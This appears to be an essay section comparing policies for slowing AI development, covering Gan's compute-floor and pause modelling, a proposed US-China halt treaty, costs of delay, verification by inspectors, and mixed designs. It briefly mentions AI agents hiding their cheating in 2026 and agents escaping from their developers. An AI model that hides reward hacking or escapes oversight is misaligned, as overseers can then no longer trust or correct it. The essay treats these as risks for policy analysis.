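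A regulator in this model would like to promise a ceiling on the hazard of about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. It would also like to promise that no advance will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a foreign rival cannot take the lead. Without any safety knowledge, the hazard from using the final model would be 57 times the ceiling and would have to be halved 5.84 times to meet it. With all of its computing in safety research, the company needs 2.94 months for each halving, or 17.2 months in total, and the deadline allows 30.

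That result depends on a guess about how quickly safety research halves the risk. Gan chose the speed to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that a good system of safety cases would lower the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as that (17.2 divided by 30), no rule can keep both promises. If it is at least 0.69 times as productive, one policy can. Under that policy, the company does only safety research for a year, then follows its usual path a year late. Because its supply of chips has kept growing, that path takes a much smaller share of its computing, and the rest also goes to safety. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8 percent or less, but customers get no service for 30 months. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't show whether any policy would work.

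Gan compares six rules that regulators might use. The last column shows what each rule would do in the worst case, in which safety research achieves nothing.

| Rule | What the company must do | Chance of catastrophe if safety research is useless |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | reserve set shares for customers and safety, leaving little for capability | rises 5.4 points |
| Pause for customers | stop all research for a year and serve customers | falls 4.7 points if the pause comes at the start, rises if it comes after month 13 |
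| Pause for safety | stop capability research for a year and move its computing to safety | as for the other pause |
| Older research models | use only models 21 months old for capability research | rises 16.8 points |
| Safety floor | move computing from customers to safety | no change |
| Risk ceiling | slow down whenever the hazard reaches the limit | the limit holds, but the company never reaches the strongest models |

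A pause could help even when nobody learns anything, because the company comes back with more computing power and spends less time with each of the most dangerous models. Gan warns that this result assumes the danger from advancing is only proportional to speed. If faster progress were disproportionately dangerous, the overhang from a pause could make matters worse.

Of the six rules, only the risk ceiling is risk-specific, because it requires someone to define loss of control and estimate its probability. Under the ceiling, the public knows how much danger it faces each month but not how long it will wait, while the other rules fix the wait and leave the danger unknown. The wait under the ceiling is 12 months if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, 25 if it is half as productive, and 52 if it is a quarter as productive. The ceiling is also less strict than it sounds, because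 three companies that each stayed exactly at 1.6 percent a month for 30 months would create a 77 percent chance of catastrophe.

Gan also tried ten different assumptions about how safety research works. The compute floors and the pause for safety lowered the risk under all ten, the floors by 15 to 71 points and the pause by 21 to 68. The ceiling's effect ranged from raising the risk by 24 points to lowering it by 74. Somebody using robust decision making would therefore prefer rules that move computing into safety research early, even though the ceiling can do slightly better under favorable assumptions.

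These results depend on the generous assumptions that companies obey the rules, regulators can measure the hazard, and knowledge gained from early models protects people against later ones. If half of that knowledge stopped being useful as models improved, a year of safety research followed by the usual path would work only if research were more productive than Gan assumes. The 75 percent figure is one group's judgement, and the model covers only loss of control, not gradual disempowerment.

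### Halting now or preparing to act

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, considers the danger so great that the harm from an unnecessary slowdown hardly matters. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. They propose an agreement led by the United States and China to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades.

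The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require approval for those above 10^22. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The agreement would also ban research aimed at more capable general models, because more efficient methods would otherwise undermine the limits on computing.

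Scher and colleagues argue that the halt can't wait for a warning, as a supporter of conditional rules might prefer, because nobody can predict the scale at which a dangerous ability will appear. Once a company has trained a dangerous model, they argue, governments must also control everything people do with it, which is much harder than controlling a few large training runs. They add that a halt would also help with mass unemployment, misuse and power concentration. This is the most extreme form of Calero's argument for a general slowdown.

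The length of the halt is harder to defend. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks supporters of restraint sometimes forget that waiting is also dangerous. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1 percent. Safe superintelligence might lower both figures. On these estimates, another year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from misalignment by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get.

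Carlsmith expects the first few years of a delay to pass this test easily, but is less sure about later decades. Suppose the risk had fallen from 10 percent to 2 percent, and further research was lowering it by only 0.05 percentage points a year. Under this test, it would be time to go ahead, even though 2 percent is a terrible risk. Scher and colleagues would probably keep the halt in place.

Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that restricting AI today would be premature. They want governments to spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later. That means hiring experts, collecting reports from companies, auditing them, protecting whistleblowers, and letting agencies update legal definitions. They also recommend flexible tools, including if-then rules. As a warning against rigid rules, they cite California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.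 The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million.

Preparation wastes very little if there is no danger, so it does well on minimax regret in that world. In the dangerous worlds, it reduces the loss only if officials use their new powers in time. Winter and Bullock think that building the capacity will take years, and they accept that preparation alone might not be enough if transformative AI were imminent. Their plan complements a conditional rule well but can't replace one.

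People who want a complete ban can support modest rules in the meantime. Published tests and protection for whistleblowers make it more likely that the public will hear about alarming behaviour, and a government can't enforce a ban unless it knows who has the chips. But legislators may pass a modest law and feel they have dealt with the problem. Psychologists have found mixed evidence on whether agreeing to a small request makes people more willing to grant a large one. Demanding a pause outright could also backfire. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, considers such a demand a political mistake even for people who take the risks seriously.

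### Whether slowing down could increase the danger

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would increase the harm it was meant to reduce. Researchers learn to align a model by trying a method and correcting what goes wrong. Before GPT-3 in 2020, they had no general-purpose model to test, and Belrose thought the largely theoretical work they did then achieved little. A pause in 2023 would have limited them to GPT-4, which Belrose thought was already well aligned. Belrose also expected developers to move to countries with weaker rules or work illegally, and feared a sudden jump in capability when the pause ended.

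The argument about research is weaker now than it was in 2023. Belrose thought that training would almost certainly remove any secret plan to harm people, because the procedure that adjusts a model has access to everything inside it. Yet OpenAI's agents, trained with the same kind of access, hid their cheating in July 2026. This shows that researchers already have plenty of misbehaviour to study, even though the agents had no plan to kill anyone. Under a slowdown, unlike a pause, researchers would also still get new models, only less often.

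Belrose's other concerns hold up better. The essay contrasts an ideal pause with the one governments would adopt, which would probably be national, exclude chip development and end for political reasons. Supporters can reply that a national limit would be a stopgap while countries negotiated, and that governments could lift it gradually. But if the negotiations failed, a country would be left with the kind of pause Belrose warned about.

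### Defences in place of limits

A government could make society harder to harm instead of limiting AI. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They call a measure more "extraordinary" the more it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. A general slowdown clearly does the first two. They think restrictions on access protect society for only a few months, since rivals and freely available models soon catch up. Screening DNA orders, rewarding people who report software flaws, and testing the security of hospitals and power grids would help regardless of which model an attacker used.

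Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. Programs that find software flaws automatically have outperformed unaided people for years, and anybody can download them. Attackers could use them too, but defenders gained more, partly because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes went less smoothly, and that teenagers once took down major websites. Some systems, such as those of schools and small government agencies, are still poorly defended.

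This approach could greatly reduce the losses from weapons and cyberattacks without the drawbacks of a slowdown. It does much less about harms that aren't attacks. For example, hardening a hospital wouldn't stop its patients from gradually losing influence. Scher and colleagues also think that some attacks will be so cheap, and so difficult to defend against, that preparation will fail at least once.

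Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work their plan requires, and conclude that it should improve. A supporter of a slowdown could instead treat this weakness as a reason to slow AI progress, because a government that needs ten years to protect its hospitals would benefit more from extra time than one that needs two.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly, and therefore argue that drastic measures would make things much worse. The AI Futures Project replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will probably begin a cycle of self-improvement within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems would overcome the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow adoption. The two sides disagree more about how quickly AI will develop and spread than about how well a slowdown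 would work.

### Rivals abroad

A country that slows AI development alone loses ground to countries that don't. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else caught up. Risk-specific rules have the same problem on a smaller scale, because they delay only the models that trigger them.

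Carlsmith thinks that competition over AI may be closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma. Many people assume that competition makes restraint irrational, as it would in a prisoner's dilemma. There, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both wait for it, and neither wants to chase a hare as long as the other is waiting. In one of Carlsmith's examples, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if a country races and builds superintelligence first, and about 10 percent if it and its rival both go slowly.

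Suppose a country values a world that it leads at 1 and extinction at 0. If its rival holds back, racing is worth 0.5, and holding back is worth 0.9 times the value of a shared world. If a shared world is worth more than about 0.56, holding back is better, and no treaty has to force the country to do it. But a government that considers the risk of extinction negligible will race anyway, and one that expects its rival to cheat may well race too. So each side needs a way to see what the other is doing.

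Inspectors could verify a general slowdown without any new technology, according to Choussat and Khoja (2026) in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. American inspectors would work inside Chinese AI companies, and Chinese inspectors inside American ones. They could question staff, visit data centres, and read the companies' messages, code and records of computing jobs. To look for hidden projects, governments would compare chipmakers' sales records with the chips that companies had declared, and check satellite images and electricity use. Choussat and Khoja point out that American and Russian inspectors counted nuclear warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades.

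Inspectors would learn trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that determined governments can already steal most of these. That may be true, but stealing them takes effort, and companies will resist simply handing them over. Anthropic withheld some information even from METR, an American nonprofit it had invited in. The country leading in AI would have the most to lose from revealing its companies' secrets.

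Research ideas are harder to monitor than chips, which are about as easy to count as warheads. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing the treaty that banned them, and a secret team working on training methods would be smaller and easier to hide. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a cheat with a tenth of a paused leader's computing would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025, catching up would take about 15 and 31 months respectively. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, because the cheat would have fewer chips for experiments and fewer published results to copy. Even so, these estimates support Carlsmith's view that an agreement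 on computing could hold for at least a few years but would be very hard to sustain for decades.

Risk-specific rules seem better suited to domestic law, and a general slowdown to a treaty, because of how each would be verified. Within one country, a regulator can read a company's safety case and keep its secrets from competitors. Rival powers have no neutral body that both would trust with such a document, so they would find it difficult to agree that a particular model was safe enough to build. A limit on computing needs less trust, since inspectors mostly have to count chips and check how they are used.

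A treaty strong enough to stop secret research would need surveillance that could threaten freedom. Carlsmith's greatest worry about international restraint is that it could push governments to merge AI development into a single project, or let one country enforce the rules by military dominance. Scher and colleagues answer that an unrestrained race could leave superintelligence in the hands of between one and ten people. Someone who mainly fears concentrated power can reasonably find both outcomes alarming.

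Caution may set a country back less than its leaders fear. RAND's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* argues that countries well prepared for repeated AI accidents could overtake those that won the early race. The paper bases this argument on hypothetical scenarios and assumes that the accidents are small enough to recover from.

### Mixed designs

An analyst using robust decision making would try to fix the risk-specific rule's failure against unnamed dangers. To do this, the legislature could add a slowdown at half strength. Suppose the combined policy's loss is 25 if the named danger occurs, 65 if an unnamed one occurs, and 20 if there is no danger. Its largest regret is then 20 and its average loss is 36.7, both lower than under either original policy.

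The combination works because the invented figures give half a slowdown about half the benefit, which may not be true of a real slowdown. If researchers needed three uninterrupted years to solve a problem, 18 months would achieve very little. If the combination lost 85 to the unnamed danger instead of 65, its average loss would be 43.3, worse than either policy alone.

A mixed law would have risk-specific rules for biological weapons and cyberattacks, where testers can check whether the safeguards work. A speed limit, such as a waiting period or a cap that rises on a timetable, would cover the dangers that nobody can define well. Both would cover misalignment, since a drafter can prohibit some of the conduct involved, such as deceiving supervisors. The speed limit would give people longer to notice gradual disempowerment but would not stop it. It would also do little about a ruler who misused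 an existing model.

Gan's results suggest that the speed limit should also make companies move some computing into safety research, though regulators would again have to tell that work apart from capability research. Carlsmith favours renewing restraint at each new level of capability, with a way to approve the next step and standards that can change if rivals start to catch up. This is more flexible than a fixed timetable, but it reopens the dispute over what is safe enough and gives more discretion to whoever approves the step.

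A mild speed limit would satisfy neither end of the debate. Scher and colleagues would expect it to postpone a catastrophe by a year or two. Kapoor and Narayanan would object to slowing useful work over a harm that nobody had demonstrated. But they support transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, which any of the stricter policies would also need. Legislators could begin with these measures and a mild speed limit. They could then tighten the limit if agents kept escaping from their developers, or let it expire if several years passed without serious trouble.
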